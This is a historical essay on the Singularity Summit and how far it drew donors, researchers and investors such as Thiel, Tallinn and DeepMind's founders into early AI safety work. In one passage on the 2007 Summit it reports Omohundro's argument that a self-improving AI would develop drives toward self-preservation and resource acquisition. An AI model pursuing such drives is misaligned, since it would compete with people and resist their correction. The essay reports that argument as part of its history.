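# The Singularity Summit as a recruiting ground for the early AI safety community

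## What the Summit was and what its organizers wanted from it, 2006–2012

The Singularity Summit was a public conference on the future of technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small California nonprofit, held it every year from 2006 to 2012, first at Stanford University and then in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. The Institute's staff expected machines to surpass human intelligence one day, thought such machines could do catastrophic harm, and wanted to work out in advance how to make them safe. In January 2013, eight weeks after selling the Summit, the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

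What is now called AI safety barely existed as a field in those years. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) could still describe the Institute as the only organization "dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence". Anyone who wanted the field to grow had to find donors and researchers among people who had mostly never considered the problem. The Summit was one of the places where the Institute looked for them.

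### An institute short of money and people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its tax filings up to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. "Friendly AI" meant an AI whose goals would stay good for people even as it rewrote itself to become far more intelligent. In 2007 the Institute added the aim to "foster the creation of a research community" around safe AI.

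Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director from 2004, started the Summit. In April 2006, he told a sceptic in the comments below Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that he was unhappy with how little money there was for Friendly AI and how few exceptional, well-informed people were studying it. He wrote that to hire and pay such people, the Institute first had to develop "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy". A conference can plausibly help with contacts, awareness and legitimacy.

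The Institute had a small budget. Over the winter of 2005–06 it completed a $100,000 matching fundraiser with Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, who had just begun to support it. In February 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that it spent about $500,000 a year. Karnofsky's notes list full-time salaries from $36,000 for the researcher Anna Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. MIRI spent $6.51 million in 2024, about thirteen times the 2011 figure, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

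The word "Singularity" had no single meaning. Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that there were three schools of thought about it, which Bailey (2007) summarized for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge used the word for a horizon beyond which we cannot predict events, because something smarter than us exists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for the outcome of exponential progress in information technology, with humans merging with their machines. The mathematician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so rises far past human level. The Institute worried mainly about Good's scenario, while much of the public came for Kurzweil's. One attendee that year noted in the blog post *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007)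 that there was no agreed definition, and no consensus on whether a singularity would be good or bad for people.

### Seven Summits

The first Summit took place on Saturday, May 13, 2006, in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium, and entry was free. Judging by the notice and comments in *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006), the hall seated around 1,800 and there was a waiting list. Emerson insisted that the event formally belonged to Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, with the Institute as one of several co-sponsors, but he conceded that it was partly accurate to call the Institute the driving force. Kurzweil gave the keynote. The press release, which Yudkowsky passed on to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), set questions for nine of the speakers. Kurzweil was to address whether the Singularity would come gradually or suddenly and how humans would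 stay in control, and Yudkowsky was to address how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit.

In September 2007 the Institute held a two-day Summit at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, where Bailey counted about 600 people. The 2008 Summit was smaller, lasting one day in October at a theater in San Jose. Klein (2008) announced a limit of 500 in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*, and The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that the event sold out. In October 2009 the Summit moved to the 92nd Street Y in New York, where more than 800 people attended, according to Myers (2009) in the *Forbes* article *Machine Intelligence*. The Summit returned to San Francisco in August 2010 and to New York in October 2011, and the last one was held in San Francisco in October 2012.

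By 2011 the Institute put the usual audience at about 1,000. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a retrospective page with the programmes of all seven years, gives a regular attendance of "over 800", with about 25 speakers over two days. Those figures fit the Summits from 2009 on, but not those of 2007 or 2008.

A fair amount of the 2007 Summit was about AI risk. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", and Yudkowsky spoke on the challenge of Friendly AI. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would tend to develop drives toward efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity, whatever its makers intended, and that the drive to acquire resources could make it a dangerous competitor to humans. J. Storrs Hall explained why fixed moral rules would fail to control such a system. Even so, the range of views had gaps. Before the first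 Summit, the AI researcher Hibbard (2006) had complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that no speaker would argue for government regulation, and had named James Hughes as the obvious person to make the case. Hughes was on the programme a year later.

The 2010 and 2011 programmes look quite different from the earlier ones. They were mostly about futurism, with a little AI safety. For 2010 MIRI lists twenty talks and a panel. Topics included mice that regenerate tissue, brain–machine interfaces, the future of energy and animal intelligence, and the magician James Randi asked whether there is such a thing as scientific consensus. Only David Hanson's talk, on why characters are the key to Friendly AI, mentions Friendly AI in its title. In 2011 one item out of twenty-four was plainly about safety, Yudkowsky's "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence". Other topics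 that year included longevity, the economic slowdown and a history of Bayes' theorem. Titles are a crude measure, since a speaker can raise the dangers of AI under any title, and Yudkowsky also spoke in 2010 under the title "Simplified humanism and positive futurism".

The audience matched the program. At lunch in 2009 Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London. They told her they came because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investing. She also called Ariel Rabkin, a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended. He said nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the subject. Rabkin is only one student, but he belonged to the group an AI research institute would most want to hire from.

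### Who paid

Ticket prices rose quickly. In 2007 a ticket cost $50, including lunches and a reception. Emerson (2007) explained in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* that the Institute had kept the price low to draw a crowd and raise awareness. The event cost $101,577, according to that year's tax filing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) put ticket receipts at $50,000, so tickets covered perhaps half the cost. The commenter also said that the free Stanford event had cost $110,000, which the Institute and its sponsors had paid.

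Yudkowsky's post defended charging a proper price. Past Summits had been "media successes", he wrote, but they "haven't been fundraising successes up to this point". Another commenter, correcting details of the 2008 scheme, explained that donors would add two dollars for every dollar of registration. By 2009 a weekend ticket in New York cost $498. In *The Singularity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on, with some amusement, a half-price offer for readers of his blog.

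The fullest public review of the accounts came from Brandon Reinhart, an outsider who read the Institute's work but had never donated to it. He downloaded its tax returns in 2011 and wrote up what he found. His April draft, *SIAI Fundraising*, described the Summit as "nearly breaking even". The finished version, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), said it had produced a surplus in 2010, though Reinhart did not yet have that year's tax return to check this against. He also wrote that the Summit was free until 2008, which overlooks the $50 tickets. The Institute itself had made a more modest claim to Karnofsky that February, calling the Summit "(slightly) revenue-positive".

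This mattered because the budget was small. A loss of $100,000 on a conference would have equalled nearly three years of Salamon's salary. If the Summit covered its costs, the Institute could reach hundreds of people a year without taking anything from research. Reinhart therefore concluded that any donor the Summit won over came "effectively free".

There are reasons to discount this somewhat. In July 2011 the Singularity Institute asked donors, in *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), for money to fund research and to "stage the upcoming Singularity Summit". After the event it announced, in *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011), that it had raised over $300,000. A third came from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, a third from other donors during or just after the weekend, and a third from tickets. Ticket sales of about $100,000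 would roughly have paid for the 2007 Summit, but Reinhart found that costs had risen every year since, so sponsors or donors were probably still covering part of the bill. Staff time was another cost. Amy Willey, the Institute's chief operating officer, was also the Summit's executive producer from 2010 to 2012, and the public figures don't show whether the Institute counted her hours as a conference cost.

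Still, $200,000 in gifts around one weekend was a lot for an organization with an annual payroll of $350,000. By then the Summit had become a fundraiser, which it had not been in 2008.

### What the organizers hoped for, and what anyone could show

The Summit's stated purpose varied with the audience. In 2007 Emerson classed it as educational outreach, separate from research and student training. In the 2008 publicity, the aim was to build "a visionary community". In the 2011 plan, the Institute's staff wrote that the Summit spread their message, brought in money, and "sometimes brings new top-level researchers" to problems in AI. The "sometimes" seems honest, since their list of ways to find researchers included university visits, friendly professors, programming contests and the Math Olympiad, but not the Summit. The people they credited the Summit with bringing in, including the philosopher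 David Chalmers and Omohundro, had come as speakers.

Reinhart thought the Summit was a clear success, partly because it brought in surplus revenue. He argued that attendees probably gained as much from meeting each other as from the talks, and that those meetings would connect people who could solve problems with people who could pay for solutions. Coverage in *TIME*, the *Guardian*, *Popular Science* and *Popular Mechanics* had also brought the ideas to a much wider audience. He thought that as the ideas became familiar they would become respectable, and experts who had stayed away for fear of ridicule would feel free to work on them.

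He also admitted that it is "difficult to evaluate the success of conferences", because so many of the benefits arrive later and somewhere else. He cited attendance, press and revenue as evidence, but traced no particular donor or researcher to the event. Karnofsky, who took the danger from AI seriously, gave the Institute little credit for the Summit's famous speakers. He told the Institute that many impressive people had loose ties to it, such as speaking at the Summit, but that few of them endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

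### The Summit's neighbours

The Institute also found people online. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts about reasoning and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to start LessWrong, a community site where anyone could write. By 2011 LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups in more than two dozen places.

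The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of the same circle. After two trial camps in 2011, it began as a plan inside the Institute to teach LessWrong's methods of reasoning in person. It took its name in spring 2012, while it was becoming a separate nonprofit.

Effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, was forming at the same time. In 2011 the Institute's staff still called it "optimal philanthropy". GiveWell was one of its early centres. In June 2010 Karnofsky announced in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he would attend that year's Summit, and wrote that the values of the people around the Institute "overlap strongly with ours". He already knew their work from LessWrong and Overcoming Bias.

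### Three things a conference can do

Karnofsky's case shows why a list of attendees proves little. A hypothetical programmer, Dana, might attend the 2009 Summit and give the Institute $5,000 a year later.

An attendee might never have heard of AI risk before the Summit. She might have used a friend's spare ticket to hear Kurzweil, then been surprised by Salamon's talk on shaping the intelligence explosion. In that case the Summit was her *first contact*, meaning that she learned of the problem or the Institute through it.

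Or perhaps Dana had been reading Yudkowsky's posts for two years without acting on them. In New York she spent an evening with the staff, decided they were serious, and wrote the cheque. This would be an example of *deepening*, in which an existing interest turns into a donation, a job or a project.

Or she was already building an AI company and needed capital, and at the reception she met an investor who cared about the same questions. She made her gift later, with money from the company. In this case the Summit provided an *introduction* between two people who were already interested.

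The *counterfactual effect* of the Summit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This effect varies a good deal between these stories, and even within them. If Dana first heard of AI risk in New York, she might have come across LessWrong a month later anyway, in which case the Summit gained the Institute a month. But she might have had no other way to reach the investor, in which case the company might never have existed without the reception.

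## Donors and investors: Thiel, Tallinn and the founders of DeepMind

Dates can settle some of these questions for real donors. Anyone who gave money before the first Summit in May 2006 cannot have been recruited there, and anyone who was talking to Yudkowsky before attending a Summit first made contact some other way.

### Peter Thiel

Thiel was a donor before the Summit existed. His $100,000 matching fundraiser ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006, according to Timelines. He joined the Institute's board of advisors on February 13, three months before the first Summit. If anything, the influence ran from Thiel to the Summit. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's article for the magazine *1843*, describes him as the billionaire who funded the conference.

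The Summit may still have deepened Thiel's interest or helped to sustain it, since he went on giving for years. In May 2007 he backed a $400,000 matching challenge, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) publicized. Karnofsky (2011) noted that $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 the Institute had raised over the past year came from Thiel. But his giving doesn't seem to have depended on the conference. He gave $250,000 again in the year from March 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). By then the Institute had sold the Summit, and his support lasted until 2015.

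The Summit did not obviously bring Thiel round to the Institute's main worry either. Hodson reports that in a talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. A donor with that fear might well put money into building advanced AI too, as Thiel did a year later.

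### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of Skype's founding engineers. He sold his shares after eBay bought the company in 2005, and was looking for something else to do. In 2007 he came across an online essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky had first written in 1996. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 profile in Popular Science, treats this as the starting point. Tallinn himself tends to mention the blog Overcoming Bias, where he read Yudkowsky's version of Good's argument about self-improving machines.

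Tallinn spent most of a year reading Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. They were mixed in with Hanson's in no useful order, so he wrote a program that collected them, sorted them by date, annotated the cryptic links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky had stopped replying. He told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he eventually thought, "This man can write faster than I can read", and sent a cold email.

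The two met in 2009 at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, while Tallinn was in the area for other meetings, and talked for four hours. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tallinn said they had met "almost exactly 14 years ago", which points to the spring of 2009, some months before that year's Summit in New York. He doesn't mention the 2007 and 2008 Summits when he tells the story, though they took place while he was reading or about to start. After the meeting, Tallinn wrote the Institute a cheque for $5,000.

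So the blog led to the first contact, and a meeting Tallinn requested led to his first gift. The Summit is more likely to have influenced his next contribution. In December 2010 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the chief executive of a mobile-app startup called Quinly, promised to match other people's donations up to $125,000. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) calls Evans a long-time donor and Tallinn "a more recent donor and supporter". Donors met the target within the month, and the challenge raised $250,000 in all, as MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced. That was about half of what the Institute then spent in a year. Even if Tallinn and Evans split the match evenly, Tallinn's share was far larger than his first gift of $5,000, and the August 2010 Summit took place between the two contributions.

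It is not clear whether Tallinn was there. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, told him on a conference stage in 2018 that they had first met eight years earlier, when Tallinn spoke at a Singularity Summit event. Labenz remembered Tallinn saying that he had just finished what would probably be the most successful project of his life and was trying to work out what to do next. But the Summit programmes that MIRI later published list talks by Tallinn only in 2011 and 2012.

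Tallinn may have spoken at a side event in 2010, such as a dinner or a gathering of supporters, which would not have appeared in the programme. Or Labenz may have been thinking of the 2011 talk, although he dated the meeting to 2010 twice in the same conversation and Tallinn didn't correct him. In its December 2010 announcement, the Institute mentioned a talk Tallinn had recently given "on the Singularity and his life", but that was to a group of entrepreneurs in Finland. The Institute also praised the August Summit and its 22 speakers, and would surely have pointed it out if Tallinn had been one of them. Most likely he attended something around the 2010 Summit but did not speak on the main stage, though this rests mostly on Labenz's memory.

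Even if Tallinn did attend, he had by then known Yudkowsky for more than a year. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, and had become a donor after finding none. A Summit would have been a convenient place to look for critics, but he would probably have found them anyway, since he was willing to spend days searching and had already written software to get through a blog.

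The donors who took up the match did not need a conference either. Readers reported their gifts, including one of 500 Canadian dollars, in the comments on the LessWrong post *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. One commenter joked that the Institute had found a way to sell karma points, the site's measure of standing.

The Summit's part in Tallinn's giving is easier to see from 2011. He spoke in New York that October and gave about $100,000 of the money the Institute raised around the event. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he called the conference valuable as "a venue for discussing and disseminating these ideas". The Summit seems to have deepened his commitment, or at least to have been a good occasion for a gift he was inclined to make. But he gave MIRI another $100,000 in the year from March 2013, when there was no Summit to prompt him.

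How Tallinn came to the community matters because he went on to fund many other organizations. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and contributed close to $200,000. A couple of years later he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, and in 2015 Elon Musk gave it $10 million. By the time of the Popular Science profile, Tallinn was supporting 11 organizations. He had given MIRI over $600,000 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute over $310,000.

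Tallinn's grants have since become larger. *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (Aaronson, 2022) reports that in January 2022 he gave Aaronson $200,000 to pass on to charities of Aaronson's choice. This was the same amount that it had taken to start the Cambridge centre, and Aaronson was one of several people with such a budget. Tallinn also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*. By 2023 he had invested in around 180 startups, and he led the first funding round of Anthropic, now a leading AI company.

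Tallinn describes his part in the new institutes as lending his reputation to arguments that others had made. He says he persuaded Price that the risk was real, while Tegmark was already close to believing it. On the evidence, most of the credit for recruiting Tallinn to this work belongs to Yudkowsky's writing rather than to the Summit.

### Hassabis goes to San Francisco

Tallinn's concerns about AI predate DeepMind. He met Yudkowsky in Millbrae a year and a half before Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London company in November 2010. In the *Fortune* article *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, Kahn (2020) mistakenly wrote that investing in DeepMind "first ignited his concerns". DeepMind is still part of the Summit's history, as its clearest example of an introduction.

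Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. In August 2010 he gave a talk at the Summit titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can). He said some researchers had tried to write out all the rules of thought by hand, and others had tried to copy the brain's physical wiring. He proposed to copy the brain's general methods instead, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep. His opening slide showed a small blue swirl and the name DeepMind. According to Hodson, this was the company's first public appearance.

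Hodson calls the lecture "an alibi" and writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit because he really wanted a minute with Thiel. Hassabis later said much the same. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year", he told the *New York Times*, in remarks repeated in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023). His own account is useful because he declined to be interviewed for Hodson's article, and most of Hodson's 25 sources spoke anonymously.

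Hassabis met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He knew that Thiel loved chess and expected most people who approached him to ask for money, so Hassabis talked instead about the bishop and the knight, which are considered equal in value but have different strengths. Thiel was interested enough to see all three founders the next day, and he decided to invest.

DeepMind raised about £2 million in that first round, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Business Insider gives his investment as about $2.25 million, the same sum at the exchange rate of the time.

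Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*'s retelling of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. According to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end.

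The Summit seems to have made Thiel's investment much more likely, and probably earlier. Hassabis evidently thought that the conference was his best way to reach Thiel, since he spent a year on it. Thiel was also hard to replace. Few investors wanted to fund AGI in 2010, and Hassabis recalled that even Thiel had never before invested outside the United States. However, if Mallaby's version is right, Legg already knew Yudkowsky, who worked for an institute that Thiel had funded for almost five years, and could have asked him for an introduction by email.

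Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google paid around $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014, so a stake of that size would have been worth roughly $6 million. Writers often name Tallinn beside Thiel as one of DeepMind's first backers, but he has said that his fund took no part in the first round.

It is less clear whether the Summit also introduced Tallinn to Hassabis. Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that he "had to walk up to Demis at a conference", but did not name it, and he told Manifold that he had known Hassabis since about 2011. The conference could have been the October 2011 Summit or another AI conference that year.

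### Money for building AI

Thiel's $2.25 million investment in DeepMind is hard to count as a success for AI safety. It was the largest sum with a clear link to any Summit, and it went to a company trying to build the kind of machine that worried the organizers. The same money would have paid for more than four years of the Institute's work at its 2011 rate of spending. It was also more than the $1.6 million that Thiel's foundation had given the Institute in total by 2018, by Popular Science's figures.

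The founders took the dangers of AGI seriously from the start. Hassabis first met Legg at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). They sold the company to Google on the formal conditions that Google keep the technology out of weapons and that an independent committee oversee any AGI. Hodson reported that the two sides signed a contract, drawn up by senior London barristers, that would give an ethics board control of DeepMind's AGI. All three founders reportedly sat on the board.

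Hassabis also had a plan for making AGI safely. As Tallinn described it to Manifold, DeepMind would build up a comfortable lead over its competitors, then eventually stop and use the lead to work on safety. Tallinn said the plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI came along, because people and ideas moved between the companies and kept them roughly level. A company that slowed down alone would now drop out of the race.

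This also turns part of the defence into a criticism. Kahn says OpenAI started out as "a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind". If so, DeepMind's early success helped create the competition that wrecked its founders' plan, and the Summit had a small share in that. TBPN Digest reports that Hassabis told Mallaby he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward, and that Mallaby acknowledged Hassabis had slipped on the commitment about military uses.

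Tallinn had a narrower reason for investing. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he did not want to speed these companies up, so he tried to put in "just enough to have a voice". He eventually joined DeepMind's board. He held about 1% of the shares, so his money can't have accelerated DeepMind much. It is less clear what he achieved by having a voice. He said of AI companies in general that he doesn't think he can make one do something it doesn't want to do.

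The introduction to Thiel was one of the most useful things the Summit did if AGI was coming anyway and it was better for people who worried about it to get there first. But if adding a serious competitor mostly shortened the time left for safety research, the introduction did harm. Which view is right depends on how long the field would have taken to reach the same point without DeepMind, not on the founders' good intentions, and nobody knows how long that would have been.

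### MIRI's larger donors

Thiel and Tallinn are only two donors, and both are unusually rich. The best evidence about a wider group is a small survey. Early in 2014, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come into contact with it. About 35 people answered. Of these, 21 had come through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and 4 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction he had been publishing in instalments since February 2010.

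So Yudkowsky's writing accounts for about 25 of the 35, or 71%, which leaves about 10 people for every other channel. MIRI did not break this group down, but it might include people who heard from a friend, read a newspaper article or came from the effective altruism movement, as well as people who went to a Summit. The Summit's share could be anything from zero to 29%, but is unlikely to be near the top of that range.

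The numbers are small, so one donor more or fewer would move the result by about three percentage points. The survey also counts each donor's first contact equally, whether they gave $3,001 or far more. Jed McCaleb, an entrepreneur, gave $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP that year, nearly a third of everything MIRI raised.

The timing also makes the Summit's influence look smaller. MIRI asked its question more than a year after the last Summit, while LessWrong and the Harry Potter story were still bringing in new readers. Anyone who discovered the Institute at the 2007 Summit, gave for three years and then lost interest would not appear. Nor would donors who mainly liked the Institute's work on rationality and moved their money to CFAR when it became independent. Some supporters had also bought Summit tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because they bought one. Tickets in New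 York cost $498, so a loyal attendee could spend a fair amount on the Institute over several years without ever becoming a $3,000 donor.

More seriously, the published figures cover only first contact. Any LessWrong reader whom a Summit finally persuaded to give would appear among the 21. This makes little difference in Tallinn's case, but the event may have mattered more than the reading for other donors.

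Blog readers could also become donors without attending a conference. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1*, an anonymous donor from 2013 describes being introduced to the subject by Yudkowsky's writings and persuaded by arguments on LessWrong. The donor then spent four months checking the case, including Karnofsky's published criticism of the Institute, which increased the donor's trust in it. Other things still delayed the donation until that summer's matching challenge "finally forced my hand". The challenge's deadline prompted this donor to give, as the Summit weekend may have prompted donors in 2011, and the challenge cost much less to organize.

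In that year's fundraising, MIRI found it very hard to win new donors who had not already spent a long time with its ideas or those of the rationality and effective altruism communities. This suggests that the Summit was a poor way to attract large gifts from newcomers. A stranger who came to hear Kurzweil would probably have needed months of reading before making one. MIRI decided that in future it would usually direct new people to those communities first, rather than press them for an immediate donation.

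## Researchers, staff and early effective altruists

Most of the people who came to work for the Institute found it through Yudkowsky's writing, as its larger donors did. The Summit's programmes can give a different impression, because several speakers later became well known in AI safety.

### On the stage

The Summit gave Anna Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser and Julia Galef an audience, but it didn't recruit them. Salamon was already working for the Institute when she gave two talks in New York in 2009. Muehlhauser had been the Institute's executive director for eleven months when he spoke in 2012 on the promise and peril of the Singularity. Galef, who spoke that weekend on rationality and the future, was already at CFAR.

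Chris Olah, who later became a leading researcher in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, appeared on stage at the 2012 Summit. MIRI's programme lists him in a session of Thiel Fellows, young people whom Thiel's foundation paid to work on their own projects instead of attending university. His place on the programme came through the fellowship, and nothing in the programme suggests that the Summit led him to his later work.

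Tallinn and Tegmark, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, both spoke at the Summit in New York in October 2011. Tegmark's talk was titled "The future of life: a cosmic perspective". They may have met there, but a shared programme is weak evidence of that, and they could easily have met elsewhere.

### The Visiting Fellows

From 2009, the Institute tried out new people through its Visiting Fellows Program. Fellows lived and worked together in a house in the Bay Area, usually for a few months. The Institute's 2009 accomplishments page, quoted by Timelines, called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many Fellows had first discovered the organization there. The Institute gave no figures, but it had little reason to overstate the website's role at the expense of its own conference.

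The Institute also advertised on LessWrong. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered readers a summer of projects in the Bay Area, with some chance of staying on. The following year's notice, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), directed applicants who wanted a better idea of the Institute's work to videos of past Summits, and mentioned that Fellows would help at the August Summit.

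Mike Blume's route is the best documented. Kaj Sotala, another Fellow, interviewed him in 2010 for his blog (xuenay, *Travel diary, days 38-47*). Blume had been studying for a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Santa Barbara. His roommate recommended the webcomic XKCD, which led him to Reddit, where people were linking to Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias. They made him uncomfortable because he still considered himself a Christian and felt, reading them, that he was fooling himself. He kept reading, and when LessWrong opened he became one of its more highly rated authors.

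Until then, Blume was only vaguely aware that Yudkowsky worked for an AI institute. Then Salamon passed through Santa Barbara and proposed a meetup for local readers. The next day she talked with him about existential risks, threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. She argued that with billions of lives at stake, someone with only a 0.1% chance of making the difference would in effect be saving millions of people. Blume asked his department for a leave of absence, moved north for the summer of 2009, and never went back to his doctorate. When Sotala interviewed him, he was looking for a programming job, hoping to pay for food and housing for two or three interns.

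Blume's first contact came through the blog, and a conversation with Salamon at a small meetup in his own town deepened it. She might have had the same conversation with him at a Summit, but the meetup was enough.

In February 2011 the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that the program cost about $15,000 a month, which over a year would be more than a third of the Institute's spending. They said it had almost paid for itself in donations. It ended in that form a month later, and a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it.

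Insiders later disagreed about the program's purpose. In a 2012 comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one wrote that it was mostly meant to develop people for useful roles, including replacing the existing management. Another doubted this, recalling that the house had a points system that rewarded LessWrong karma and conference papers but gave nothing for improving the organization. When this person offered to help run the Institute, they were told they were "too competent" and should start another business.

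Even so, some newcomers rose quickly. Louie Helm, who was taking over the house's computer systems from Blume in 2010, became director of development in September 2011. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the Institute by November.

LessWrong was much slower to produce researchers. After the 2011 Summit, a reader complained on the site that years of Yudkowsky's blogging had apparently not brought the Institute a single full-time researcher on Friendly AI. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Institute, replied that growing numbers of talented mathematicians and computer scientists were showing interest and that some had begun doctorates in AI, but he conceded that the Institute did not yet have much of a research team for them to join. That would have limited any recruiting channel, including the Summit, because someone inspired by a talk in 2009 could donate or volunteer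 but had hardly any research jobs to apply for.

### What attendees got from it

Few people seem to have written about what attending a Summit did for them. Their accounts are mostly about meeting people, and none describes a career in AI safety that began there.

In *Singularity Summit 2012*, the science blogger Razib Khan (2012) explained why he was going to the Summit for a third time, after attending in 2008 and 2010. He liked the list of speakers, and he also had "a lot of socializing to do". He had left the Bay Area in the summer of 2011 and hadn't seen his friends from Berkeley's LessWrong community since.

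Another 2012 attendee skipped most of the talks because meeting people seemed a better use of the time. This attendee met investors, startup founders, curious locals, and LessWrong readers or people who thought like them. CFAR's table was a good place to find the last group. Salamon was there, and the table had chocolates, a flip chart and free copies of the first seventeen chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. The attendee had also hoped to work out how to judge organizations working on existential risk and what to do personally to make the world better, but nobody had a concrete answer.

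A third account from that year suggests the Summit did reach outsiders. About half of the people this attendee met during the breaks had travelled a long way and paid a fair amount to be there, though they had no close ties to the community and didn't always know its ideas. The weekend could have been the first contact with AI risk for some of them. In his report on the event, Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), Khan wrote that people might come in through Kurzweil's books and talks, then join the rationalist community and learn to see Kurzweil as one voice among many.

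LessWrong and the Summit could therefore help each other. LessWrong was free to read and reached far more people than any Summit, but most of its readers lived far from the Institute. Once a year, the Summit let readers meet the Institute's staff and each other in person. A Kurzweil fan at the Summit could also pick up a free booklet at CFAR's table, then read the rest online at home.

It is hard to say how much the Summit added to this. LessWrong readers could already meet through local groups, and meetups like Blume's were far cheaper than a theater in New York. But local meetups could not easily bring together a reader from London and a founder from San Francisco, and the Summit was one of the few ways to do so.

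### Karnofsky and GiveWell

Holden Karnofsky, who later directed large sums to AI safety, first heard about the problem in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he recalled hearing about it from people he met in 2007 in the circle around Overcoming Bias. He named Shulman and Michael Vassar, later the Institute's president, among the people he was meeting.

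Holden Karnofsky had known about AI risk for about three years when he announced on the GiveWell blog in June 2010 that he would attend the Summit. He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he was open to changing his mind and presented the Summit as a way to learn more. Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student who later became a prominent effective altruist researcher, replied the same day that he had a lot of questions about existential risks and had been meaning to ask Karnofsky about them.

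Nothing confirms that Karnofsky attended the Summit, which took place on August 14 and 15. By August 27 he was again arguing about existential risk in the comments under his post, without mentioning the Summit. He still saw no meaningful chance that any of the ideas he had heard for directly reducing existential risk would help, and he worried about "Pascal's mugging", in which someone persuades you to pay for an extremely unlikely outcome only because the stakes are enormous.

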